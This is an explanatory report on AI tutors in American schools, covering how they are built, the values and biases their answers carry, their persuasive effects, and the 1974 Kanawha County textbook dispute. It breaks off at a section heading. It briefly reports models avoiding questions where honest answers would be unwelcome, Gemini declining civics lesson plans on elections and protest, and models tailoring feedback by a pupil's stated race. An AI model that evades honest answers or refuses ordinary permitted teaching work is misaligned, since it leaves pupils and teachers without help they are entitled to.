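# Community consent for AI tutors that carry values: what past school curriculum disputes show

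## What is an AI tutor, and who decides what a public school teaches?

An AI tutor is software that converses with a pupil to teach, explain, ask questions or give feedback. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. One of the first to reach American schools in large numbers was Khanmigo, which the nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023. Schools used teaching software long before that, but the older programs worked from lessons and hints written in advance, so a buyer with enough time could read everything a child might see. An AI tutor composes each reply after the pupil types something, so nobody can read its answers beforehand, and two pupils who ask the same question may get different ones.

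Every reply from an AI tutor involves choices. If a thirteen-year-old asks why the American Civil War began, the tutor may start with slavery or with a quarrel over states' rights, and it may answer at once or first ask what the pupil already thinks. Its answers therefore carry implicit values, which are unstated preferences about what is true, important, proper or good teaching. Researchers have begun to measure these values. Public schools have settled procedures for making such choices about textbooks, and American communities have fought over the results for well over a century. Whether those fights are a useful guide to AI tutors depends partly on how a tutor comes to answer as it does, and on who normally has the right to decide what pupils learn.

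### How a tutor is built

The work begins with a model developer, a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Its engineers train a program on an enormous amount of text from websites, books and other sources, and the program learns to predict the next word, or more exactly the next fragment of a word. After this training it can continue almost any passage plausibly, and it has picked up a great deal about subjects such as algebra and the Civil War, along with the ways people usually write about them. The developer chooses and filters the text without any involvement from schools.

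A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer trains it further to give the kind of answers the developer prefers. In one common method, people write good answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of the model's own answers and choose the better one in each. The developer trains a second program to predict these choices and adjusts the model until its answers score well with that program. Some developers also have a model compare answers using the company's written principles. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this further training, including how readily it hedges, what it declines to discuss and whether it takes a side.

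The tutoring vendor usually rents a developer's model instead of building its own. The vendor writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that pupils usually don't see. Khan Academy's instructions make Khanmigo withhold answers and offer hints and questions. The vendor also decides what information the model receives about each pupil. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, the organisation gives Khanmigo information about a pupil's mastery of a skill and prompts it to offer a review of earlier skills when needed.

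This layer can change a good deal without any change to the underlying model. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. A parent might welcome that result and still object to withholding answers from a struggling child, because doing so reflects a view of good teaching that not everyone shares.

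Some vendors add a restricted set of curriculum documents. The software searches them for passages relevant to the pupil's question and gives these to the model before it replies. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Revamps Platform for School Districts* (2025) reported that Khanmigo's guidance draws on Khan Academy's own content in this way. A district could in principle supply its own documents instead. Either way, the documents narrow the answers without fully determining them, because the model still supplies the wording, the emphasis and anything the documents leave out.

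The school district decides whether to buy the tutor, which pupils get accounts and which rival tools to block. Teachers decide when pupils use it. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where teachers could follow pupils' progress on a dashboard and adjust the exercises the platform had picked for each child. Those controls affect which problems a pupil gets, but give teachers little say over what the tutor writes about those problems. Parents' votes therefore have the least influence on the people who most influence a tutor's answers.

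### Who normally decides

In the United States, the states have the main authority over what pupils learn, and federal law forbids the federal education department from directing the curriculum. Each state adopts standards, which list what pupils should know and be able to do by the end of each grade. About twenty states, including Texas, California and Florida, also review textbooks and publish lists of approved ones, though the lists are more binding in some states than in others. A school board, usually elected, governs each local school district. It approves courses and instructional materials, the legal category for textbooks and other teaching content that a school authority must review or approve. Teachers then choose the examples, the pace and the extra reading within the board's limits. Parents who object to what is taught therefore know, at least roughly, which body to complain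 to.

Other countries divide this authority differently. In England the national government sets a national curriculum, but schools choose their own books and software, with no official list. Religious education is an exception, because many areas agree its syllabus locally. In Germany each of the sixteen states writes its own curricula, and most states approve textbooks before schools choose among them. South Korea has a single national curriculum, and its textbooks are either the government's own or commercial ones that the government has authorised.

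### How a textbook arrives, and how a tutor does

When a typical American district chooses a new eighth-grade textbook, a committee of teachers, often with some parents, reads the competing books and scores them against the state standards. Florida law requires such committees to include parents and to meet in public. The district displays the favoured book, people can complain about it, and the school board votes in an open meeting. The process is slow and many parents ignore it, but it ends with a fixed text and a recorded vote by board members whom voters can remove.

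For the first year and a half of the Hamilton County trial, Khanmigo appeared on the exercise page as an icon that pupils could click. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the tutor to open by default shortly after the page loaded. A broader redesign followed, which starts the tutor automatically during practice because pupils had not been seeking its help on their own. Khan Academy told administrators that the redesign would reach American classes, including those in partner districts, in late June 2026. On a companion page for teachers, it addressed its opt-out instructions to users who were "not a teacher or student in a classroom".

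Khan Academy made this change openly. Hamilton County's schools had agreed to use the product, and Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* describes more than a year of work with districts, teachers and pupils before the redesign was released. Few parents would object to a chat window that opens by itself in remedial mathematics. But a company could change a tutor that discusses evolution or a novel about race in the same way. A textbook publisher could not replace pupils' printed copies within a month of rewriting a chapter.

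A first purchase may not come before the board either. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Tennessee programme costs roughly $15 per pupil per year, or $9,000 for a school of 600, and many districts let staff sign contracts of that size without a vote. The staff who handle software purchases check price, privacy and whether the product works with the district's other systems, but they seldom ask how it would explain the Civil War. Stanford SCALE, a research initiative at Stanford University, complains more broadly in *AI is in nearly every classroom* that districts' buying decisions shape how millions of pupils learn "with almost no infrastructure to evaluate whether any of it is working."

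Teachers often use generative AI in schools that have not bought an AI tutor. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety per cent said teachers in their school were using generative AI by June 2025, compared with 6% three years earlier. Seventy-six per cent had no licence or contract for AI tutoring, and 58% had no written AI policy. Campos and Singleton call the spread "decentralized, bottom-up". Fewer than 2% of the principals they invited replied, which would normally be a reason to distrust the results, but they weighted the answers to match schools nationally. They also paid randomly chosen groups more to take part, and their main comparisons between kinds of school held steady as more reluctant principals joined.

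Districts can also involve the community. *Districts and AI*, from CRPE, an education research centre at Arizona State University, describes how Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a large district in North Carolina, surveyed its whole community about AI, set up a steering committee and allowed only the tools it had approved, keeping ChatGPT out of classrooms. Some states define instructional materials broadly enough to cover software, so a school board there could put an AI tutor through the same review as a book. Reviewers could read the system prompt, if the vendor agreed to show it, or a sample of conversations, but neither is what pupils will see.

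### How many pupils use one

The number of students who use an AI tutor depends heavily on whether one counts only products built for tutoring. In Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 from April and May 2026, 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 68% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini and 14% used tutors such as Khanmigo, so about one teenager in ten used a product built for tutoring. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from a separate survey that March, implies that about six in ten American children aged 9 to 12 had used AI for schoolwork.

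General chatbots count as AI tutors here because many pupils use them that way. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 secondary pupils from late 2025. Finding answers to homework was the most common school use, at 61%, but 51% named explaining challenging concepts. A pupil who asks ChatGPT on a phone to explain photosynthesis gets an answer shaped by the developer's preferences, with no tutoring vendor, district or teacher in between.

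Schools have limited power to stop this. In Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey, which predates the bans of autumn 2026, 23% of teenagers said their school banned AI. Among those who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had been blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those blocked had used their own device to get around it.

Use has also grown quickly. The research institute RAND found that the share of American pupils and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 15-year-olds for PISA, its international comparison of school systems. On average across its members, 46% used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, while 14%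 never or almost never used them for schoolwork, according to its *Student school life and beyond*.

Pupils may barely talk to a tutor that their school provides. In Hamilton County, 96% of the pupils with access messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

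### Acceptance, legitimacy and consent

Figures like these bear on acceptance, which means that people use or tolerate something, whatever they think of how it was decided. A decision is legitimate, by contrast, when the people it binds have good reason to regard it as rightly made, even if they disagree with it. Surveys and protests are decent evidence of whether people accept a decision, but weaker evidence of whether it is legitimate, because people can tolerate a decision they know nothing about or resist one that followed every rule.

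Consent is one of the things that can make a decision legitimate, but it matters whose consent is meant. Families may each consent for their own child, either through an opt-in, where a child takes part only if the parent agrees, or an opt-out, where the child takes part unless the parent objects. An opt-out counts silence as agreement, though a silent parent may not have read the letter. A community may also consent through a vote of its representatives, as when a school board approves a textbook, and the vote binds the families who lost. The most demanding version requires every affected group to agree, so any one of them can block the decision. In England, for example, a local syllabus for religious education must be approved by four committees, which represent the Church of England, the other faiths and denominations, the teachers and the local council.

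An AI tutor can be accepted without being legitimate, and the reverse is also possible. In a hypothetical district, a vendor adds a tutor to the mathematics platform in a summer update and extends it to history the following spring. Pupils like it, and parents do not complain, mostly because they have not heard of it. The tutor is accepted, but it lacks legitimacy because nobody who answers to voters has considered whether it should teach history. In a neighbouring district, the board publishes the system prompt and a few hundred sample conversations, hears two evenings of testimony and votes four to three to license a civics tutor, as state law allows. Parents on the losing side admit that the vote was fair, but they tell their children not to use the tutor, and several teachers never switch it on.

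## What values does an AI tutor carry?

An AI tutor can carry values without giving an opinion. Values enter through the facts it includes and their order, the subjects it declines to discuss, its way of teaching, and the personality its makers give it. A single question can involve all of these, for example if a fifteen-year-old asks whether the atomic bombing of Hiroshima was justified.

### One question, several choices

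Americans disagree about whether the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were justified. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 35% thought they were, 31% thought they were not, and a third were unsure. A tutor could begin with the deaths that American planners expected from an invasion of Japan, or with the civilians who died in Hiroshima, and be accurate either way. Estimates of the dead in the two cities run from roughly 100,000 to over 200,000, so even quoting a figure involves a choice. Pew itself wrote in its background note that the bombings "hastened the end of WWII", though some historians give more weight to the Soviet Union's declaration of war on Japan two days after Hiroshima.

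Researchers who test how models frame history run into the same difficulty. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) pairs a mainstream account of each of 500 contested events, drawn from 45 countries and regions, with a documented revisionist account, and compares models' answers with both. But it does not treat the mainstream accounts as definitive.

The values an AI tutor expresses may also depend on the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers had Anthropic's Claude models reason about whether to launch a nuclear strike. In the scenario where a launch was least justified, one model used moral vocabulary in 93% of its French runs, 80% of its Japanese runs and 43% of its English runs. The researchers chose their list of moral words after reading the reasoning, which makes it easier to find a gap, and a simulated launch decision differs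 from a history lesson. Still, a pupil who asks about Hiroshima in Japanese might well get an answer with more moral language than a classmate who asks in English.

A tutor can also avoid the question. It might only list arguments on both sides, which looks neutral but implies that reasonable people could come down on either side. Few parents would want a tutor to imply that about slavery. Chatbots also sometimes refuse outright. For *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in August 2024 for lesson plans on the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics course. Gemini produced nothing for seven of them, including those on elections and political protest. Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections that year. Some avoidance is harder to notice. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang,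 Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

If the tutor does take up the Hiroshima question, it has to make several choices about how to teach it, and teachers disagree about all of them. It could explain the main arguments at once, or first ask what the pupil would need to know in order to decide. The second approach takes more effort, and a pupil with homework due in an hour may find it maddening. When the pupil types a weak paragraph, the tutor can praise it or say that it has no evidence. It can keep the pupil working alone, or suggest arguing about the question with classmates or asking a grandparent.

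A tutor's persona also matters, because a tutor that writes like an older friend probably has more influence than one that writes like a reference book. The adolescents in *I am here for you* (2025) read two chatbot conversations, one in a warm, personal style and one that was open about being software, and rated each for trust and emotional closeness. The warm style appealed especially to those who were socially and emotionally vulnerable.

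### Measuring a model's preferences about education

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, tried to measure such preferences directly. "Preference" here means a consistent pattern of choices, with no claim about what, if anything, lies behind it.

Autenrieth first asked human experts what they thought. Ten specialists, mostly in education and computing, met for a half-day workshop and drew up 48 principles, in eight areas, for an AI system used in teaching. A panel of 23 then rated each principle from 1 to 9. Autenrieth counted a principle as agreed if at least 70% of the panel gave it an 8 or 9 and the middle half of the ratings lay within one point of each other. Twenty-nine principles passed, including all seven about learning, such as tolerating errors and letting pupils work things out for themselves. None of the four about emotion and aesthetic experience passed.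 In a third round, 17 of the experts chose between concrete versions of the disputed principles.

Autenrieth turned each principle into three short scenarios, one that followed it, one neutral and one that contradicted it, making 144 in all. In one scenario, the AI shows several examples and asks "What do you notice?" In its counterpart, the AI explains the rule completely before any practice. In December 2025 Autenrieth showed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 every possible pair of scenarios, 10,296 of them, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". Each pair came up ten times, five in each order, for 102,960 choices.

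A small example with invented numbers shows how such choices become scores. Take three scenarios: in X the tutor asks the pupil to find the pattern, in Y it explains the rule, and in Z it simply gives the answer. Suppose the model picks X over Y nine times in ten, and Y over Z seven times in ten. The scoring method, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, gives each scenario an average utility μ and a random variation σ around it. The chance of picking X over Y is then

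P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY) / √(σX² + σY²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the square root equals 1 for every pair, a 90% win rate means a gap of 1.28 and a 70% win rate a gap of 0.52. With Z set at 0, Y scores 0.52 and X scores about 1.81. These scores predict that X will beat Z about 96% of the time. If the model in fact usually picked Z over X, its choices would run in a circle and no set of scores could fit them. A model that always answered "A" would pick each scenario five times in ten, which the method treats as indifference.

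Autenrieth found that GPT-5.1's preferences were almost always consistent. Only 22 of 10,000 randomly chosen triples were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), whereas random answering would have produced about 2,500. The fitted scores predicted the model's favourite in 92.79% of the pairs, and in about three quarters of the pairs it gave the same answer all ten times. Automatically adapting material for a pupil with impaired sight scored highest (+6.62), and "What do you notice?" came fifth (+5.07). Portraying Western culture as superior scored lowest (−9.65), and sorting learners by cultural background and classifying pupils by performance also scored near the bottom.

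These figures overstate how principled the model is. A third of the scenarios follow the panel's principles, a third are neutral and a third contradict them, so two in every three pairs compare different kinds of scenario. Any respondent that reliably picked the nicer-sounding option would look coherent. The agreed principles also reflect one panel's preferences. No expert ranked an achievement-oriented approach first, and 82% ranked it last. Many parents would disagree, and most German states sort children into different kinds of secondary school at about the age of ten, largely by their marks.

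Autenrieth's central finding is that GPT-5.1 takes coherent positions even where experts remain divided. Only one of the 17 experts in the last round wanted an AI to give emotional support itself. Eight wanted it to recognise stress and refer the pupil to a person, and eight saw a place for both. Yet scenarios about emotion won 60% of their comparisons, more than those in any other area. The experts also split over whether an AI should actively pass on values (five), stay neutral (three) or do both (nine). GPT-5.1 firmly rejected giving false balance to unequal views (−6.28) and favoured marking scientific consensus (+5.15).

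This comparison isn't quite like for like, because the 60% averages over every scenario about emotion, including those that contradict a principle. It may mean only that the bad options in the emotion scenarios were milder than praising Western superiority. A tutor can also refuse to treat a fringe claim as equal to established science and still be neutral about values. Autenrieth has a better argument, which does not depend on the scores, that a tutor replying to a frustrated pupil must either offer comfort or not.

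Autenrieth tested one model, in German, at one time, without any tutoring instructions. The larger problem is that the test made the model choose from fixed answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) objects to such political tests because people who use chatbots rarely restrict the answers that way. The wording of a question affects people's answers too. In 2015, Pew found that 56% of Americans called the atomic bombings justified, according to *New Poll Finds More Americans Question Atomic Bombings of 1945*, a post on the Antiwar.com blog. That survey offered no "not sure" option, while the later one that found 35% did. Some of the fall may be a real change of opinion, but nobody can tell how much. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), researchers studying Sweden's 2026 election gave models writing tasks that users might ask for, because a questionnaire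 may miss a leaning hidden in the text. AI companies face the same choice of method when they test their models for political even-handedness.

### What models produce when they write lessons

The models' lessons look quite different from GPT-5.1's stated preferences. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics problems written by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 1,477 from Illustrative Mathematics, a well-regarded American curriculum. About 81% of the models' problems required pupils to compute something, compared with 49% of the curriculum's. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems required pupils to analyse someone's reasoning. When the researchers asked the models for a varied set of problems, the share requiring computation fell only to 64%.

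The models' feedback on essays was also narrower. Of the comments written by 61 experienced teachers, 48% asked for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, compared with 73% of the models' comments. The mathematics comparison may be a little unfair, since the curriculum had a planned sequence of varied problems and the models had to write one problem at a time. Still, a tutor that writes problems one at a time for each pupil works in much the same way. A district that chose a tutor because its model expressed support for discovery learning could end up with a lot of arithmetic practice.

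The civics lesson plans that Trust and colleagues collected were similar. Only 10% of the 2,230 activities required pupils to analyse, evaluate or create anything, and 45% required them only to recall facts or listen. Requesting a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference.

Trust and colleagues also looked for content about the experiences of women, ethnic minorities and other groups that textbooks have often neglected, and found none in 94% of the activities. Plans on the Civil War and civil rights covered the constitutional amendments that followed the war but left out Frederick Douglass and Ida B. Wells. This evidence suggests that the plans lean towards an old-fashioned civics course. But the rating scale gives its highest marks to lessons in which pupils take social action, and a conservative parent might be reassured that so few activities covered these groups.

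Other evidence suggests that the same model leans the opposite way politically. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o when it wrote those civics plans, and *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o tended to give historical events a liberal framing. A model can leave out Douglass and still describe a strike sympathetically. A model's average leaning is also a poor guide to a particular lesson. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's position on one topic can differ from its overall position, and that models differ from one another.

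### Whether the answer depends on who asks

An AI tutor may also answer the same question differently depending on who the pupil is, or who its instructions say the pupil is. For *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment several times on each of 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, changing only a line about the pupil. One model advised a pupil described as Black to write about how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Pupils described as white were more often told to avoid the first person and stick to evidence.

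For each group, the researchers picked out the twenty words that most distinguished its feedback and measured how common they were. For pupils described as English learners, these words, including "spelling", "verb" and "mistake", rose from 4.9% to about 8.7% of the counted words. For pupils described as Black, the words included "powerful" and "systemic" and rose from 1.0% to about 2.9%. Because the researchers chose the words for being distinctive in this same feedback, some increase was guaranteed, and only its size is informative. Names alone, without a stated race, had smaller and less consistent effects. Education Week (2026) noted that these models commonly underlie school products such as MagicSchool, though the study did not include the newest models.

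In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five models tutor a simulated pupil through problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The pupil was also a language model, and its instructions never changed, but the tutor's instructions might describe the pupil as a girl, an immigrant or a child from a low-income family. Another model then scored the tutor's replies on criteria such as whether they spotted mistakes or gave away answers.

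Stated language and immigration background made more difference than gender or income. The largest average gap was 0.28, between native English speakers and others in one model's physics tutoring. On this measure, 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means every difference goes in the same direction, so 0.28 is roughly a 64–36 split. The averages ignore direction, so they don't show which pupils were taught better. Chance alone can also produce averages above zero, so the many gaps near 0.10 are hard to interpret. Training a model specifically to tutor changed the gaps but didn't remove them.

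Studies disagree about which student characteristics affect the explanations AI models give. *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, by Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, found differences by race, sex, income, disability and national origin in more than 17,000 explanations from nine models. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) examined science and mathematics explanations for Indian and American students. Every model varied the complexity of its explanations with a student's stated income, but caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reported a Common Sense Media finding that AI assistants for teachers recommended more punitive plans for hypothetical pupils with names common among Black Americans.

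Some adaptation is desirable. A child who is learning English may want help with verbs, and human teachers also tend to give minority pupils more praise and less criticism. A district can limit unwanted adaptation by withholding background information from the tutor, although a pupil's name and writing still give clues. But whether a struggling writer should get encouragement or blunt correction is a question of values on which people disagree, and an AI tutor can treat each child differently without any parent knowing.

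### Whether talking with a model changes minds

A tutor's leaning matters more if pupils pick it up. Shu and colleagues had 1,912 American adults read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on minority history. Some read Wikipedia's version and others one of three from GPT-4o, all factually accurate. They then answered questions on related issues, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default version averaged 3.57.

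Readers of GPT-4o's text ended up 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than readers of Wikipedia. If one picked a reader at random from each group, the GPT-4o reader would be the more liberal about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to write with a liberal slant, the effect doubled to 0.28. A conservative slant moved opinions by 0.13 in the other direction, mostly among readers who were already conservative. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o moved readers left or Wikipedia moved them right.

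Conversation also seems to change people's views, although the experiments measure this in different ways. *DeliberationBench* (2026) included 4,088 Americans, some of whom talked with a model about policy for about ten minutes. About 44% of those who did reported that it had changed their views, and the six models had very similar effects. The changes also tended to match those in deliberative polls, where ordinary people discuss an issue at length with balanced information, which is a fair reason not to treat every change of mind as manipulation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% who talked with a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants in three groups, so the exact percentages mean little.

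It is less clear how long such changes in attitude last and what they lead to. The three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured participants' attitudes on a scale of 0 to 100 before and immediately after the conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations changed both attitudes and behaviour, such as signing a petition, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Warning people about an AI's political bias seems to reduce its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive when Republicans were warned that it leans left and Democrats that it leans right.

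There is little evidence on young people. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), 40 high school students answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits, a subject they had studied. A robot argued for an answer to each question, and was wrong on two. The students sided with the robot 94.4% of the time when it sounded certain and 71.4% when it sounded unsure. Students with more experience of language models were more likely to follow it, even when it was wrong on the easy questions. The experiment tested only circuits, and pupils who defer to a machine on that subject may not do so on Hiroshima.

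None of these experiments followed children through a school year, which is the period that matters for a tutor. Small shifts might add up over nine months, or they might fade between sessions and be outweighed by the influence of parents, friends and teachers, so multiplying 0.14 by the number of school days would not give a sensible estimate. Many pupils, like those in Hamilton County, also use their tutor too little for it to matter much. A trial could measure pupils' views in September and June, but US federal law bars schools from requiring pupils to reveal their political beliefs in a survey funded by the education department unless a parent agrees.

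### How a tutor differs from a textbook

Textbooks carry values too, and American parents have long complained about them. But pupils who share a textbook all read the same paragraph about Hiroshima, and a parent can read it and object to a specific sentence. An AI tutor's answers can vary between pupils, so a parent can object only to what it told one child, and the school can reasonably reply that it usually answers differently.

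A school board that reviews sample conversations can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a tutor gives a seriously slanted answer in one conversation out of every 200. Reviewers who read 100 conversations would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one. If pupils held 10,000 conversations in a term, about 50 would contain such an answer. Reviewers can do better by asking the questions most likely to cause trouble, but pupils will think of others.

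The values can also change after the review. Trust and colleagues noted that companies update their models often, sometimes within weeks or days, so they recorded the model, version and date of their chats. They could not identify a specific version for Copilot. Changing a chatbot's instructions can be enough to change the values it expresses. Shu and colleagues mention Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after its instructions changed to permit "politically incorrect" claims. Most changes are far milder, and a vendor may make one to correct a bias. But a board that approved a tutor in May has no assurance that pupils will get the same one in October, unless its contract fixes the version or requires notice of changes.

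Like a teacher, an AI tutor answers each pupil differently, and nobody approves its words in advance. But parents can meet a teacher, and a principal can talk to one. A teacher's leanings reach perhaps a hundred pupils a year, while a single model may power the tutors in thousands of schools. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, quoted in CSBA's *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*, warned that AI tools for teachers can act as "invisible influencers" on what pupils learn.

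A tutor has one advantage over both. If the vendor stores the conversations, a district could search a year of them for mentions of Hiroshima and read what pupils were told, which no one can do with a year of classroom talk. But someone would then be reading what children wrote when they thought it was private.

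## What turned earlier school changes into public fights?

Schools change what they teach every year, and most parents never hear about it. Studying only the changes that led to boycotts would therefore make common features, such as a textbook written in another state, look like causes. The 1974 dispute over textbooks in West Virginia and parents' fight against Summit Learning, a teaching program, in Connecticut and Kansas between 2017 and 2019 allow a better comparison, because many other schools adopted the same material quietly.

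### Kanawha County, 1974

Kanawha County covers about 900 square miles around Charleston, the capital of West Virginia. In 1974 it had 121 public schools and 45,000 pupils, some from the city's professional families and others from mining valleys where independent fundamentalist churches were strong. The district had closed more than fifty schools over the previous decade, and many rural children now travelled to larger ones.

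The first fight began in 1969, when the district announced a health course that included sex education. An eleven-member advisory council had approved it unanimously, but no member came from the rural Appalachian communities. Alice Moore, the wife of a fundamentalist minister, attacked the course as anti-Christian and won a seat on the school board in 1970. The district then quietly dropped sex education.

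The Kanawha textbook dispute began when the state board of education told districts to choose only materials that accurately portrayed the contributions of minority and ethnic groups. State law allowed only educators on textbook committees, so four teachers and a principal picked the district's new English and reading books. The district had scrapped its advisory council in 1973, and the lay group that should have replaced it never started work because too few educators applied to join a companion committee. James Moffett, who tells this history in *Storm in the Mountains*, had edited some of the disputed books and so was not neutral, but he takes the rural families' sense of exclusion seriously.

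On 12 March 1974 the committee recommended 325 titles. The district displayed them in the county library for a month, but few residents came to look. On 11 April the board approved the list. *A History of the Kanawha County Textbook Controversy, April 1974* (Candor, 1976) records that Moore complained a month was too short and persuaded her colleagues to hold a separate vote on buying the books. She then read some of them and was appalled. She telephoned Mel and Norma Gabler, a Texas couple who reviewed textbooks from a conservative Christian standpoint, and they airmailed her lists of objections throughout the summer.

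Moore first publicly attacked the books for their relaxed attitude to grammar. By a meeting on 23 May she was calling them filthy, unpatriotic and biased in favour of black people. A mothers' club circulated a petition against materials that would "encourage skepticism or foster disbelief" in a list of institutions that included marriage, belief in a supernatural being and free enterprise. The local NAACP and the state's Human Rights Commission supported the books, and ministers issued statements on both sides. A local newspaper polled thirteen pupils on the street, and most thought the real issue was whether they could read black authors.

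More than 1,000 people came to the board's meeting on 27 June. By then the petition had over 12,000 signatures. After nearly three hours of testimony, the board voted three to two to buy everything except eight books for senior high school. It also agreed to put parents on future selection committees. The board's president, Albert Anson, cast the deciding vote. He had lost his seat in the May election to Douglas Stump, who had criticized the board for not listening, but state law kept Anson in office until January. Many protesters therefore believed they would win if they could keep the fight going until Stump replaced him.

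During the summer, protest groups handed out fliers with what they said were passages from the books. Some came from the eight books the board had rejected, and others from books nobody had proposed, including one that showed how to use a condom. In the first week of term, the schools sent the real textbooks home to quash the rumours. Some parents who could not find the passages accused the district of hiding the worst books.

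Schools opened on 3 September to a boycott. Parents kept an average of 9,000 pupils at home in the first week, and 80% to 90% were absent from some schools in the upper valley. About 3,500 miners refused to cross the parents' picket lines, and Charleston's bus drivers did the same a week later. On 11 September the board withdrew the books for a thirty-day review by eighteen citizens. Marvin Horan, a minister who led one of the protest groups, signed the agreement but repudiated it the same night, when a crowd at a ball park made clear that it wanted to continue the protest.

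Gunfire wounded two men near the picket lines. Attackers dynamited one elementary school and firebombed another while both were empty, and they shot at school buses. Most of the review committee wanted nearly all the books back, but a breakaway group of six rejected nearly everything and wrote almost 500 pages of objections. Less than an hour after the group presented its report on 30 October, about fifteen sticks of dynamite exploded under a gas meter at the board's offices.

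### How it ended

The board met again on 8 November in a Charleston arena, with metal detectors at the doors and fewer than 100 people in the seats. It adopted two rules unanimously. The first excused pupils from using any book their parents found objectionable on moral or religious grounds, and the second barred teachers from indoctrinating a pupil in morals or religion against the wishes of the pupil or the parents. The district would send home a form on which parents could list the books they did not want their child to read. The board then voted four to one, with Moore against, to return the books to classrooms, except for the elementary series *Communicating* and the senior high part of the series *Interaction*, which went to school libraries.

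Accounts of that meeting differ. The West Virginia Humanities Council's *The Kanawha County Textbook Controversy* gives the vote as three to two and says pupils needed a signed slip from a parent to borrow the library books. Candor gives the vote as four to one, which is probably right because he used the board's minutes. According to the Mountain Messenger, a local newspaper, pupils could also go to the library while their class discussed a disputed book.

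This compromise did not end the boycott. Only about 70% of pupils attended on 12 November, the next school day, and a sniper soon fired on two state police cars escorting a school bus. The governor had refused for two months to commit the state police, saying the dispute was local. They began working with the sheriff on 12 November, which school officials regarded as the turning point. Most pupils were back by Christmas. Horan later received a three-year sentence for conspiring to bomb schools.

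On 21 November the board adopted new rules for choosing textbooks, which resembled the Gablers' own. Books had to encourage loyalty to the United States and teach traditional grammar, and they could not contain offensive language or ask pupils personal questions about their families. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, complained that a strict reading of the rules would exclude even McGuffey's Readers, the moralising nineteenth-century schoolbooks.

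Parents also gained a formal but advisory role in choosing books. In February 1975 a committee of fifteen lay members and five teachers rejected parts of all four social studies series on offer for elementary schools. The state superintendent ruled that the educators who made the official choice did not have to follow the committee's advice, and the board approved a series in March over Moore's objection. The following autumn the board returned even *Communicating*, the most disliked series, to classrooms. Moffett reports "Not a rustle of objection," but the Mountain Messenger reported that some schools refused to use any of the recommended books.

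Some protesters left the public school system and began to organise private Christian schools in November 1974. Such schools were also multiplying elsewhere in the country for other reasons, and the boycott cannot explain all the growth in West Virginia. In April 1975 the board tried to win families back with a public school that promised basic skills, strict dress and patriotism, but it abandoned the plan because too few applied. Perhaps few parents wanted such a school, or those who did no longer trusted the board to run it.

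Candor estimates that up to a fifth of the county's pupils missed at least two months of school. Teachers became cautious about subjects far from the original complaints, and one asked a principal whether the school could defend a biology lesson on the sexual reproduction of molluscs.

### The same books without a fight

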